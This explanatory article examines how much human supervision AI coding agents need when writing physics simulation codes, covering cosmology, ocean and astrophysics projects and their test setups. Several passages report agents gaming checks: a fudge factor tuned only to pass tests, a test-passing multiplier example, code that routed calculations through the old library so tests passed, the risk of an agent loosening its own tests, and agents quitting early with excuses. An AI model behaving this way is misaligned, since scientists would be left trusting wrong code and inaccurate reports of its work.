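# How much human supervision AI agents need when building physics simulation software

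## Coding agents, simulation codes and the published cases

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps. It works inside a repository, the folder that holds a program's files and their history. Since early 2026 physicists have used such agents to write simulation codes, programs that calculate how an ocean, a gas cloud or the early universe behaves. Several of these physicists have published records of the work, including which errors the agent corrected without help and which a physicist had to catch. These records are the main evidence on how much human supervision the agents need.

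### What a simulation code does

Physical laws usually take the form of equations for quantities that vary continuously in space and time. A computer holds only finite lists of numbers, so the programmer replaces the continuous problem with one about a finite number of points or cells. This step is discretisation. Ho (2026), in *Aether.jl*, describes a common version of it, the finite-volume method, for a code that simulates gas and magnetic fields in space. The method divides space into cells and stores one average per cell for each quantity, such as mass density. That average changes only through what flows across the faces of the cell and what appears inside it:

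$$\frac{du}{dt} = s - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i} a_i\, q_i$$

Here $u$ is the cell average, $V$ the volume of the cell, $a_i$ the area of face $i$, $q_i$ the outward flow per unit area through that face, and $s$ any source inside the cell, such as heating. The program evaluates the right-hand side for every cell, advances the averages by a short time step, and repeats. The step must be short enough that no wave crosses much more than one cell during it.

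FESOM2, an ocean and sea-ice model that climate researchers use, covers the sea surface with triangles. It keeps temperature and salinity at the corners and horizontal velocity on the triangles themselves. The coarsest mesh used in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) has about 130,000 surface points and 48 depth levels, and a simulated year on it takes 17,280 steps. Researchers turn the large numerical output into maps, averages or spectra.

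Those numbers almost never equal the exact solution. Smaller cells and shorter steps bring them closer at a higher computing cost, so a test has to accept some difference, and a programming error that shifts the result by less than that passes. Much larger errors can pass too. Take this function for kinetic energy:

```python
def kinetic_energy(mass, speed):
    return 0.5 * mass * speed
```

A kinetic energy function that fails to square the speed still runs without an error message, because nothing in the programming language records that the result should be an energy. A test with mass 2 and speed 1 also passes, because the wrong and correct formulas both give 1. With the same mass and speed 3, the function returns 3 instead of 9.

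Simulation codes often use units in which typical values equal one, so a test at speed 1 is less contrived than it looks. Similarly, cosmologists usually test a code at a fiducial point, a standard set of physical parameters. *Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the Planck 2018 set. A code can give the right numbers at the fiducial point and wrong ones everywhere else.

### How a coding agent works

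Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the company's coding agent as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. When told to fix failing tests, the agent runs them, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The language model chooses each step, and the software around it supplies the tools. A person can interrupt at any point or leave the agent running overnight.

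The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which holds the conversation, the files it has read and the output of the commands it has run. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from the beginning. Work can become less reliable well before that. Ho found a noticeable decline past roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), although some models have advertised windows of a million.

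Building a simulation code takes far more work than fits in one context window, so physicists divide the work into sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent, which starts with no memory of earlier runs except what is in files. Agents therefore rely on a memory file in the repository, which records decisions, failures and conventions for later sessions. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and many other agents look for one named AGENTS.md.

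Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, used a running log of finished tasks, accuracy figures and failed approaches. One sample entry lists an equation solver that could not handle the problem and the solver that replaced it. Without such entries, the agent repeats failed approaches in later sessions. Koldunov and colleagues kept separate files for the current phase's plan, lessons learned and end-of-session handoff notes.

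Memory files can contain errors, and an agent may not follow them. In *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026), the file grew to several hundred lines and needed regular human review because some early entries recorded tentative conclusions that later proved wrong. Anthropic describes the contents of these files as context, not enforced configuration. To guarantee that an action is blocked, the user has to install a hook, a script that runs automatically before the action.

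Agents save their work in commits, which are snapshots of the repository that the version-control program git stores with a note on what changed. Mishra-Sharma told the agent to commit after every meaningful unit of work and to run the tests before each commit. Commits make it possible to return to an earlier version after a mistake, and to supervise the agent from a distance. Mishra-Sharma followed progress on a phone while queueing for coffee. When supervision is this loose, the agent relies mainly on test results to judge whether a change was an improvement.

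### Reference codes and reference tests

Every test needs an expected value, but for a simulation that value is often unknown because nobody can work it out by hand. The review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), which draws on 62 studies, covers developers' use of other programs, analytic solutions, measurements and expert judgement instead.

The most convenient substitute is a reference code, an established program whose output developers take as correct. The papers often call it an oracle. A reference test compares the new code's numbers with those from a reference code or another independent source.

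Whether a project has a reference code depends mostly on what others in the field have released. Mishra-Sharma set out to rebuild CLASS, an open program that predicts the statistical properties of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, so CLASS could supply the expected values. Nguyen's project had CLASS-PT, an extension of CLASS that predicts how galaxies cluster. A reference code also has limited precision. CLASS and CAMB, the other standard program for predicting the microwave background, typically agree to about 0.1%, and Mishra-Sharma used that as the target.

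Koldunov and colleagues were in the strongest position to check their code. They were translating an existing model into other programming languages, so any departure from its behaviour was a bug by definition. Even so, they could not expect the first translation, from Fortran to C, to match the original digit for digit, because a new language and compiler change the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. They compared multi-year statistics of the simulated ocean instead.

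Baker and colleagues had much less to compare their code with. It computes spectral distortions, which are tiny departures of the microwave background from a perfect thermal spectrum. CosmoTherm, the program used for most earlier work on the subject, is not open source. Its public output includes tables of how the spectrum responds to a burst of heat at a given time, but no such tables exist for processes that add photons directly. The team relied instead on formulas that hold in limiting cases and on curves in published papers for those processes.

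Ho started from an empty repository with a new design, although many codes for astrophysical gas already exist. Ho took expected values from standard problems with exact solutions, such as the Sod shock tube, in which gas at high pressure suddenly meets gas at low pressure. Where no exact solution exists, Ho compared a run with another run of the same code at much higher resolution, or checked a property that must hold exactly, such as mirror symmetry. The comparison between resolutions is the weaker check, because a wrong term in the equations would appear in both runs.

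### The C compiler project

Much of the working method came from outside physics. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. The agents ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model for two weeks. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor. Nobody directed them from task to task. A script started a new session whenever one ended, and each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder.

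Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. According to Carlini, the check on the agents' work had to be nearly perfect, or they would solve the wrong problem. Existing test suites supplied hundreds of separate cases that the agents could share out. The Linux kernel did not split up this way, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes.

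The solution was to use GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test program compiled more of those files with GCC until only a few could be at fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

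In this setting the tests captured nearly all of what correctness means, because a compiled program either behaves as it should or does not, and comparison with GCC shows which. The tests missed some defects that do not make a compiled program give wrong answers. The finished compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with every optimisation switched off, and Carlini judged the quality of its source code to be well below an expert's.

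Nguyen argues that in physics, code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A simulation code has to produce the right numbers for the right reasons, because scientists will run it at parameter values that no test covered.

The physicists still kept much of the method. Nguyen wrote tests before code, kept a shared log, and ran parallel sessions on competing explanations of a bug. The tests printed at most 10 lines on success and 20 on failure, so that their output would not fill the context window. Mishra-Sharma replaced the large team of agents with one agent working in sequence, with helper agents where needed. A small error early in a calculation of the microwave background shifts everything after it, and a single agent seemed better suited to tracing such an error.

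### The five main cases

Mishra-Sharma's code, CLAX, appeared in March 2026. Nguyen's CLAX-PT followed in May, the FESOM2 port in June and Ho's Aether.jl in August. The physics publisher SciPost published spectroxide, by Baker and colleagues, on 2 December 2026.

| Code | Built by | Agent and models | Time | Size | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAX: microwave background | Mishra-Sharma | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | A few days | No line count given | CLASS |
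| spectroxide: spectral distortions | Baker and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.6, later 4.7 | About two months from February 2026 | About 12,000 lines of Rust | Analytic limits, published spectra, CosmoTherm tables |
| CLAX-PT: galaxy clustering | Nguyen | Claude Code, Sonnet and Opus | 12 work days, 57 sessions | About 2,100 lines of Python (JAX) | CLASS-PT |
| FESOM2 port: ocean and sea ice | Koldunov and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 10 days with commits for C, 7 for C++ | About 20,000 lines of C and 31,000 of C++, from 74,000 of Fortran | The original Fortran model |
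| Aether.jl: gas, magnetic fields and dust in space | Ho | Claude Code and Codex | 60 sessions, 8 July to 30 August 2026 | Design documents for 17 modules, in Julia | Exact solutions and standard test problems |

The times are not directly comparable, because the two months for spectroxide include writing the paper, while the FESOM2 figures leave out days when nobody saved a change. The supervisors' expertise also differed. Mishra-Sharma had only a general familiarity with such codes and wanted to see how far an agent could get with little steering from a non-expert, whereas specialists in ocean modelling directed the FESOM2 port.

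The five cases are also not independent of one another. Mishra-Sharma, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of spectroxide, and CLAX-PT builds on CLAX. All five projects used Claude Code. Ho names OpenAI's agent Codex alongside Claude Code, and Nguyen mentions a parallel Codex session on a related part of the analysis.

### Levels of human input

Nguyen's record has the most detailed vocabulary for describing who did what. Its unit is the supervision event, which is one documented issue in a project, classified by how much human input it took to resolve. The faulty kinetic-energy function can illustrate these levels of input.

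An autonomous fix is a correction the agent finds and makes without human input beyond the tests and standing rules. For example, suppose a reference test at speed 3 fails because the code returns 3 instead of 9. The agent looks up the formula, sees that the speed should be squared, and corrects the code.

A human-accelerated fix is a correction the agent made after a human pointed out a symptom, such as a wrong magnitude. Here the physicist points out that fast particles have far too little energy and leaves the agent to find out why.

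With a domain hint, the human goes further and gives the agent a physics concept that shows where the cause lies, in this example that kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed. In Nguyen's classification, the corresponding label also means that a general request to reconsider the design had already failed.

A rejected solution is an agent's solution that passed the tests but that a human rejected as physically wrong. For example, suppose the only test uses speed 3 and expects 9, but the code returns 3. The agent can pass the test by multiplying the result by 3. A physicist would reject this fix because the extra factor of 3 has no meaning in mechanics.

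Even an autonomous fix depends on human work, because someone chose the reference code and set the standing rules. The levels cover only the help given after that preparation. The projects also count different things, so their totals differ for reasons unrelated to the agents.

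## Errors the agent fixes alone, and errors it fixes after a hint

Of the 15 supervision events in CLAX-PT, Nguyen classifies ten as autonomous fixes and two as human-accelerated. Most of these twelve were bookkeeping errors, such as reading a matrix in the wrong order or applying an unneeded unit conversion.

### What CLAX-PT computes

Galaxies gather in groups and filaments, with large voids between them. Cosmologists describe this clustering with the power spectrum, $P(k)$, which gives the strength of density fluctuations at each wavenumber $k$. A small $k$ means a long wavelength, so it corresponds to fluctuations over large distances.

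While the fluctuations are weak, each wavelength grows independently of the others. The power spectrum in this approximation is the linear power spectrum, $P_{\rm lin}$, which programs such as CLASS calculate. As the fluctuations grow, gravity makes different wavelengths affect one another. CLAX-PT calculates the first correction for this, the next-to-leading-order or "one-loop" correction. Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS*, the paper that introduced CLASS-PT, give the total for matter as

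$$P(k) = P_{\rm lin}(k) + P_{22}(k) + P_{13}(k) - 2c_s^2 k^2 P_{\rm lin}(k)$$

The term $P_{22}$ covers pairs of waves that combine into a wave with wavenumber $k$:

$$P_{22}(k) = 2\int \frac{d^3q}{(2\pi)^3}\, F_2^2(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{k}-\mathbf{q})\, P_{\rm lin}(q)\, P_{\rm lin}(|\mathbf{k}-\mathbf{q}|)$$

The function $F_2$, called a kernel, describes how strongly two waves combine. $P_{13}$ is a similar integral with a different kernel. The last term stands in for small-scale physics that researchers cannot calculate from the theory, so they have to fit its coefficient $c_s^2$ to data.

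In galaxy surveys, astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion also shifts the light. Clustering therefore looks different along the line of sight than across it. CLAX-PT calculates how the power spectrum depends on the angle to the line of sight and summarizes the result in three curves. The monopole is the average over all angles, while the quadrupole and hexadecapole describe the variation with angle. A set of coefficients, the most important of which is $b_1$, relates the clustering of galaxies to that of matter.

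Direct evaluation of the integrals is slow. CLASS-PT instead writes the linear power spectrum as a sum of power laws, 257 of them in its default setting, because the integral over power laws has an exact formula. What remains is a sum over a table of numbers, the matrix $M_{22}$:

$$P_{22}(k) = k^3 \sum_{m,n} x_m(k)\, M_{22}^{mn}\, x_n(k)$$

Here $x_m(k)$ is one power law with its coefficient. Only the coefficients depend on the cosmological parameters, so the program can load the matrix from a file, and a typical run takes about 0.3 seconds. CLAX-PT repeats the calculation in JAX, a Python library that can also compute the derivative of each output with respect to each input. A program that fits cosmological parameters to data needs fewer steps when it has these derivatives.

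### The correction loop

The set-up had four parts, which Nguyen adapted from Carlini's compiler project: a reference code, a shared changelog, short test output, and parallel sessions for competing explanations of a bug. For each part of the calculation, the project first ran the reference code, CLASS-PT, and saved its output. It then added a test to compare the saved numbers with the new code's output, before the agent wrote that code and ran the test. By the end, the reference tests covered nine spectra at hundreds of values of $k$, with errors below 1%.

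An error almost anywhere in the calculation could make the final spectrum wrong, so the agent compared intermediate quantities in the Python program and CLASS-PT. For example, if the power-law coefficients agree but $P_{22}$ does not, the error must be in the matrix or in how the program multiplies it. After locating the discrepancy, the agent read the corresponding part of CLASS-PT's source, transcribed the correct version into Python and reran the tests.

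After fixing an error, the agent logged the fix in the changelog, the project's memory file. On the third day, for example, it logged a correction to a grid's spacing, and no later session returned to the problem. Even with the changelog, 33 of the 57 sessions went into a design that could not work.

In the compiler project, Carlini kept test output short by sending the details to a log file. He put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could find them with a text search. The tests also precomputed summary statistics so that the agents didn't have to recompute them.

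### Errors that the agent fixed alone

The first two fixes in Nguyen's list, both from 2 April 2026, concern the storage of $M_{22}$. Swapping the two power laws doesn't change the exact formula for the matrix's entries, so the matrix is symmetric. For example, the entry in row 1, column 3 equals the entry in row 3, column 1. A program can therefore store only the diagonal and the half above it, which is called packing and here means storing about 33,000 numbers instead of 66,000.

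The entries are complex numbers. Physicists often work instead with Hermitian matrices, in which the mirrored entry has the opposite imaginary part. If the stored entry is $2+3i$, its mirror image is $2+3i$ in a symmetric matrix and $2-3i$ in a Hermitian one. The sum for $P_{22}$ gives both entries the same weight, so unpacking the matrix as Hermitian cancels the imaginary part of every off-diagonal entry. The program still runs but returns the wrong spectrum.

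The companion error was about order. Python normally stores a matrix row by row, while LAPACK, a standard library for matrix calculations, goes column by column. For a complete symmetric matrix this makes no difference. For a packed one it does, as a matrix with three rows shows:

| Order of storage | Entries (row, column) |
|---|---|
| Row by row | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) |
| Column by column | (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3) |

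A program that expects the wrong order swaps entries (1,3) and (2,2). With 257 rows, almost every entry ends up in the wrong place.

The grid-spacing error was in a different part of the code. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 150 megaparsecs apart (a megaparsec, or Mpc, is about 3.3 million light years). This excess appears in the power spectrum as small ripples. Large-scale motions of matter smear the ripples out, so the code has to separate them from the smooth part of the spectrum and damp them. Chudaykin and colleagues sample the spectrum at 65,536 points, decompose it into sine waves, remove waves 120 to 240 and fill the gap by interpolation.

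Removing sine waves 120 to 240 works when the points are evenly spaced in $k$, because the ripples then repeat at regular intervals. A ripple of the form $\sin(150k)$ goes through about 334 half-waves over the range that CLASS-PT samples. The program splits the waves into odd and even sets, so the ripple falls near number 167 in each set, well inside the removed range. The agent had spaced the points evenly in the logarithm of $k$, an easy mistake because the matrix method in the same program requires that spacing. On a logarithmic grid, the ripples crowd together towards large $k$ and spread over many sine waves, so the removal takes out the wrong part of the curve. Another fix on the same day replaced linear interpolation in this routine.

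Tests can check this step only to a limited precision. Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026), in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum*, describe a separate JAX program for the same spectrum. They separated the ripples once with sine waves and once with a smoothing filter, and the results differed by about 1% around $k = 0.1\,h/{\rm Mpc}$. An error smaller than that could be mistaken for a difference in method.

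On 4 April the agent found that its matrices for redshift space were incomplete. The one-loop correction in redshift space contains powers of $\mu$, the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, up to $\mu^8$, and each power needs its own matrix. Matter alone needs five matrices for $P_{22}$ and four for $P_{13}$, and galaxies need more. Chudaykin and colleagues considered the formulas too cumbersome to print and referred readers to the program, so an agent with only the paper would have had to derive them.

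A later fix removed factors of $b_1$ from the leading term of the hexadecapole. In linear theory the galaxy power spectrum is $(b_1 + f\mu^2)^2 P_{\rm lin}$, where $f$ describes how fast structure grows. Only the $\mu^4$ part contributes to the hexadecapole, and its coefficient is $f^2$, so the leading term should not contain $b_1$.

One entry in the list corrects a test instead of the code. The hexadecapole passes through zero, and near that point a tiny absolute difference becomes a large relative one, so correct code can fail a 1% tolerance. The accuracy plot for CLASS-PT has a spike for the same reason, because the one-loop correction changes sign near $k = 0.1\,h/{\rm Mpc}$. Changing the measure of error was reasonable here. But an agent that can change its own tests could also loosen one that had caught a real error, so a human has more reason to review this kind of fix than the others.

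Each code error had a correct counterpart in CLASS-PT and changed numbers that the agent could compare. The agent could repair each one without redesigning the program or knowing much physics. For example, recognizing that entry (1,3) in one program is entry (2,2) in the other doesn't require knowing why galaxies cluster.

### Errors that the physicist noticed by their size

The comparisons missed the errors that led to the human-accelerated fixes. One of these errors involved $h$, the expansion rate of the universe today in units of 100 km/s per megaparsec, which is about 0.67. Cosmologists often measure distances in Mpc/$h$, a habit from when the expansion rate was poorly known. Wavenumbers then have the unit $h$/Mpc, and the power spectrum, which has the dimensions of a volume, has the unit (Mpc/$h$)³. CLASS-PT uses $h$/Mpc in its matrix method but 1/Mpc when it separates the ripples,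 so that the separation does not depend on $h$.

Every conversion between the two systems multiplies a quantity by some power of $h$, and the agent got two of these wrong. One error multiplied spectra by an extra $h^3$, which made them too small by a factor of about 3.3 for $h = 0.67$. The other was in the $b_4$ correction, which grows as $k^4$. The code divided $k$ by $h$ before squaring it, although $k$ was already in the right unit. This made the correction too large by a factor of $1/0.67^2$, or about 2.2.

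A comparison of shapes cannot detect such a factor. Suppose the reference code returns $P(k)$ and the new code returns $A\,P(k)$, where $A$ is a constant. To compare the shapes, a test divides each curve by its own value at some wavenumber $k_0$:

$$\frac{A\,P(k)}{A\,P(k_0)} = \frac{P(k)}{P(k_0)}$$

The constant cancels, whether it is 1.01 or 3.3. A plot with a logarithmic vertical axis has a similar drawback, because the wrong curve has the same shape as the right one, shifted up or down.

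Nguyen pointed out that magnitudes were off, and the agent found the cause. The detailed list classifies the $b_4$ error as human-accelerated and the $h^3$ error as autonomous. The $b_4$ error was classified differently in a second pass through the log. Both errors are slips in the same unit conversion, so the $b_4$ error is unlikely to have been beyond the agent's ability. It was probably harder to notice, because it affected a single term that vanishes in any test that sets $b_4$ to zero, while the extra $h^3$ made whole spectra too small.

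The other fix that a human sped up concerned the coefficients of a small-scale correction to the quadrupole and hexadecapole. Kobayashi and Akitsu explain that, with one common choice of power laws, the matrix method omits the contribution of very short wavelengths to $P_{13}$, so the program has to add it separately. This contribution is proportional to $k^2 P_{\rm lin}(k)$, and its size depends on the viewing angle through fractions such as 61/315, 16/35 and 46/105. A wrong fraction changes the contribution's height but not its dependence on $k$, so a comparison of shapes can also fail to reveal this error.

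Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an early version of Mishra-Sharma's account of CLAX, lists "tracking down factors of 2" among the work that agents do well. The agent's work on CLAX-PT fits that description once the agent knew that a factor was wrong. The physicist supplied the ratio of the two curves without any rescaling, which an ordinary test could have done. A run at a second value of $h$ would have narrowed the search further, because an error of $h^3$ changes with $h$ and a stray factor of 2 does not. The hints are therefore weak evidence that the agent needed a physicist for this kind of error, but better evidence that a physicist was needed to check the tests, since someone has to realise that a comparison leaves out the magnitude.

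### CLAX, the project with the least steering

CLAX was built without anyone with specialist knowledge to give hints. It predicts the cosmic microwave background by following photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe. Like CLAX-PT, it provides derivatives of its results. Mishra-Sharma could not have written it alone in any reasonable time. Specialists had already built similar programs with some of CLASS's features, typically over months or years. One of these, *ABCMB* (2026), appeared shortly before CLAX and includes a detailed, differentiable calculation of how the first atoms formed.

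Mishra-Sharma's main contribution was the plan, which required all the features of CLASS, derivatives throughout and agreement to 0.1% in the main scientific outputs. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to build tests from the C source of CLASS and run them continuously. It started from scratch and worked over a few days, and Anthropic says it was restarted several times.

Some of the prodding can also be automated. Mishra-Sharma found that models sometimes stop before a long task is finished and offer an excuse, such as the late hour. Mishra-Sharma suggests a "Ralph loop", a script that sends the agent back to work and asks whether the task is really done. In the example, the script does this up to 20 times, stopping sooner if the agent confirms 0.1% accuracy across the whole parameter range. The loop addresses early stopping but gives the agent no new information about what is wrong.

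CLAX agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its outputs. That is impressive for a few days' work, though the target in the plan was 0.1%. Mishra-Sharma reports that for a while the agent tested the code only at the fiducial point, so it could catch far fewer bugs, and that it spent hours on bugs a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. Mishra-Sharma also cautions that the finished code is not production-grade, because in some regimes it does not match CLASS closely enough.

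The agent also made mistakes with gauge conventions. In general relativity, physicists can choose among several coordinate systems, or gauges, to describe small variations in density. The density at a given point differs between gauges, but anything a telescope can measure stays the same. Combining an equation from one gauge with a quantity from another gives a wrong answer, even if each is correct in its own gauge. A specialist would think of this early on. The agent could find the error by comparing intermediate values with CLASS, but more slowly.

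For errors like these, the lack of a specialist mostly caused delays. The gap in parameter coverage was more serious because it could hide errors altogether. It is unknown how many errors the agent would have fixed sooner with a hint, because Mishra-Sharma did not publish a list classifying the errors, as Nguyen did.

### When an error can be fixed without a human

In both projects, the agent could fix an error alone when a test compared the faulty number, including its size, with an independent value at parameters where the error had an effect. The agent also needed a way to find the cause. Access to intermediate values and the reference source code let it do this, and let it copy a correct version that fitted the existing design. These conditions can hold without a specialist, as CLAX shows, but gaps in the tests are then more likely to go unnoticed.

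A more recent and harder test involved galpy, a Python library for calculating how stars move in galaxies that more than a thousand papers have used. In *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, Bovy (2026) describes how Claude adapted it to run on JAX and on PyTorch, a similar library. Bovy supervised most of the work closely but was away from 26 July to 9 August 2026. During those two weeks, the agent had to make galpy's existing tests pass when JAX and PyTorch compile the code for speed, and to clear a list of known failures.

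The agent merged 74 sets of changes into a separate branch. The list of known failures shrank from 392 entries to 140, though the target was zero. Some changes broke things that had worked, but the agent found all these regressions within days and fixed them before Bovy returned. Bovy attributes the success to a "clear, limited, and verifiable goal" and thinks that decisions about what to build would have been much harder to leave unsupervised.

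Even galpy's large test suite missed some problems. Some of the new code converted its input to the old numerical library, did the calculation there and converted the answer back. The answer was right, so the tests passed even though the calculation hadn't run in the new libraries. Bovy rejected an early version of one module for this reason. A later measurement found that 220 tests, about 5% of the total, still relied on such conversions, and the project then moved those calculations to the new libraries.

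The existing tests also did not cover derivatives, which the old version of galpy could not provide in this way. The project therefore added a check that compares 761 derivatives with values from the original code. The first run found nine groups of derivatives that were wrong, zero or unconnected to the parameter in question, with no error message. In one model of a stream of stars, the derivatives were off by a factor of up to 45. All nine groups have since been fixed, and the check now runs automatically as part of galpy's test suite.

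## When the agent keeps adjusting a design that cannot work

The twelve fixes described so far took less than half of the work on CLAX-PT. The agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions on a single problem, the power spectrum in redshift space. It kept adjusting coefficients in a design that would have been wrong with any values.

CLAX-PT's spectra passed their reference tests in real space, where galaxies are at their true positions. In redshift space, where galaxies' own motions distort their apparent positions, six multipoles failed with errors between 8% and 86%.

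### Multipoles and the damping of the ripples

A multipole is a weighted average of the power spectrum over all directions. With $\mu$ again the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, its definition is

$$P_\ell(k) = \frac{2\ell+1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathcal{L}_\ell(\mu)\, P(k,\mu)\, d\mu$$

The weight $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is 1 for the monopole ($\ell=0$), $(3\mu^2-1)/2$ for the quadrupole ($\ell=2$), and a fourth-degree polynomial for the hexadecapole ($\ell=4$). For example, if the spectrum at some wavenumber is $10 + 3\mu^2$, the monopole is 11, the quadrupole is 2, and the hexadecapole is zero.

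The difficulty lay in damping the ripples that galaxy pairs about 150 megaparsecs apart leave in the spectrum. Large-scale flows have moved some of these pairs closer together and others farther apart, which weakens the ripples. The smooth part of the spectrum hardly changes because it has no narrow feature to blur. According to *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* (2018), the effect on the ripples in the recent universe is as large as the ripples themselves, so a code cannot treat it as a small correction. Codes multiply the ripples by a damping factor $e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}$, where $\Sigma^2$ measures how far the flows have moved such pairs relative to each other.

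In real space the damping is the same in every direction. In redshift space it is stronger along the line of sight, because the flows also give galaxies velocities, and these shift their apparent positions further the same way. The extra shift is $f$ times the original one, where $f$ is the growth rate of structure. The total displacement along the line of sight is therefore $1+f$ times the true one, and its square is $(1+f)^2$ times as large. Chudaykin and colleagues give the damping at any angle, which in CLAX-PT's notation is

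$$\Sigma_{\rm tot}^2(\mu) = \left(1 + f(2+f)\mu^2\right)\sigma_v^2 + f^2\mu^2(\mu^2-1)\,\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$$

Here $\sigma_v^2$ is the real-space damping, and $\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$ is a related quantity that matters only at intermediate angles. The formula reduces to $\sigma_v^2$ across the line of sight ($\mu = 0$) and to $(1+f)^2\sigma_v^2$ along it ($\mu = 1$), which is 2.89 times as large for $f = 0.7$. With the same $f$, the result at $\mu^2 = 1/2$ is $1.945\,\sigma_v^2 - 0.1225\,\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$.

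The difference is large because $\Sigma_{\rm tot}^2$ appears in an exponent. At a wavenumber where $k^2\sigma_v^2 = 0.5$, the ripples keep 61% of their height across the line of sight but only 24% along it.

Specialists know this well. *Euclid preparation* (2026), a paper on analysing data from the Euclid space telescope, likewise uses damping that depends on angle in redshift space but not in real space.

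### Why the first design failed

Without damping, the angles are easy to handle because each part of the one-loop spectrum is a function of $k$ times a power of $\mu^2$, and each power contributes fixed fractions to the multipoles. $\mu^2$ contributes 1/3 to the monopole and 2/3 to the quadrupole, while $\mu^4$ contributes 1/5 to the monopole, 4/7 to the quadrupole and 8/35 to the hexadecapole. These fractions don't depend on wavenumber or cosmological parameters, so a program can build them into its stored matrices. Computing each multipole then takes only two matrix multiplications.

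The agent had built CLAX-PT around such pre-computed projections, but an exponential that depends on angle can't be split among the multipoles in fixed fractions. For example, a ripple that starts with height 1 in every direction has no quadrupole if a program damps it equally in all directions. The correct damping produces a quadrupole because more of the ripple survives across the line of sight than along it. The table gives the multipoles for $f = 0.7$, leaving out the $\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$ term for simplicity.

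| $k^2\sigma_v^2$ | Monopole, equal damping | Monopole, angle-dependent damping | Quadrupole, equal damping | Quadrupole, angle-dependent damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.23 |

No coefficient can turn the zeros into the right quadrupole. The monopole is not zero, but a factor that corrects it at one wavenumber is wrong at another, because the ratio of the two monopole columns falls from about 0.94 in the first row to about 0.61 in the last. The right values also depend on the cosmological parameters, through $f$ and $\sigma_v^2$.

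The same design works in real space because the damping does not depend on angle. The program can damp the ripples first and then compute the integrals from the damped spectrum. The real-space tests were therefore correct to pass, but they did not reveal the problem in redshift space.

CLASS-PT contains both methods. It uses pre-computed projections when the user switches damping off. Chudaykin and colleagues explain that this shortcut no longer works once damping is present. With damping on, CLASS-PT calculates the integrals separately for the smooth part and the ripples, damps the ripples according to angle, and adds the results into a full spectrum $P(k,\mu)$. It then integrates over angle numerically, using a sum with 40 weights. For matter at the default precision, this takes about 0.75 seconds instead of 0.375.

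CLASS-PT's treatment is also approximate. The angle-dependent damping should strictly be applied inside the integrals, but the program applies it to their results. For some galaxy terms it uses damping that is equal in all directions, which changes the full spectrum by no more than about 0.1%. An agent reading the source could find this direction-independent damping in a program that gives the right answer, and would have to understand why it is acceptable for those terms and not elsewhere.

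### A general prompt and a domain hint

The agent had followed the wrong branch of CLASS-PT. It had already mapped the source code, including the branch it needed, so it had access to the solution.

Looking for wrong coefficients was reasonable at first, because on 4 April 2026 they had caused errors in the quadrupole and hexadecapole. The changelog for the sessions that followed shows a methodical search among designs of the same kind, with no repeated or contradictory attempts.

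Nguyen supervised loosely and stepped in only after several sessions without progress. Nguyen first gave the agent a general prompt to reconsider the architecture, but the agent kept its choice of branch. Nguyen then named a physics concept, anisotropic damping, or damping that depends on direction. With this hint, the agent redesigned the calculation in one session. The new version assembles the spectrum at a set of angles and integrates numerically, as CLASS-PT does when damping is on. The errors fell to between 1% and 2%.

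According to the log, the redesign took place on 8 April. The agent did not derive the correct damping formula from the CLASS-PT source until the next day, after Nguyen had rejected a fudge factor, a number that had no basis in the theory and was tuned to make the tests pass.

This order of events suggests that much of the improvement came from the new way of assembling the spectrum, before the code had the right formula. The size of the errors also supports this. The ripples are only a few percent of the spectrum's height, so wrong damping alone would not normally cause errors of tens of percent, except where a multipole is close to zero. The redesign probably also removed other faults in the old calculation.

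### How far the episode supports the explanation

Nguyen argues that when a symptom shrinks, the agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed the cause, and that it needed a physics concept to question its design. The episode fits this explanation, but it also fits others.

"Anisotropic damping" is a physics concept, but it also describes the difference between the two branches of CLASS-PT. The agent had already mapped both branches, so the phrase could have simply pointed it to the one it wasn't using. If so, a reviewer who knew no cosmology might have gotten the same result by asking what the unused branch was for, and the specialist would have been less essential than the account implies.

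Nguyen acknowledges that no controlled comparison separated these possibilities and proposes one. It would give each stuck agent one of three prompts: a general request to reconsider the architecture, a physics concept with no mention of the code, or a pointer to the code with no physics. The agents would all need to know the reference code equally well beforehand. In the actual project, one agent received two prompts, one after the other, so the second also had the benefit of following the first.

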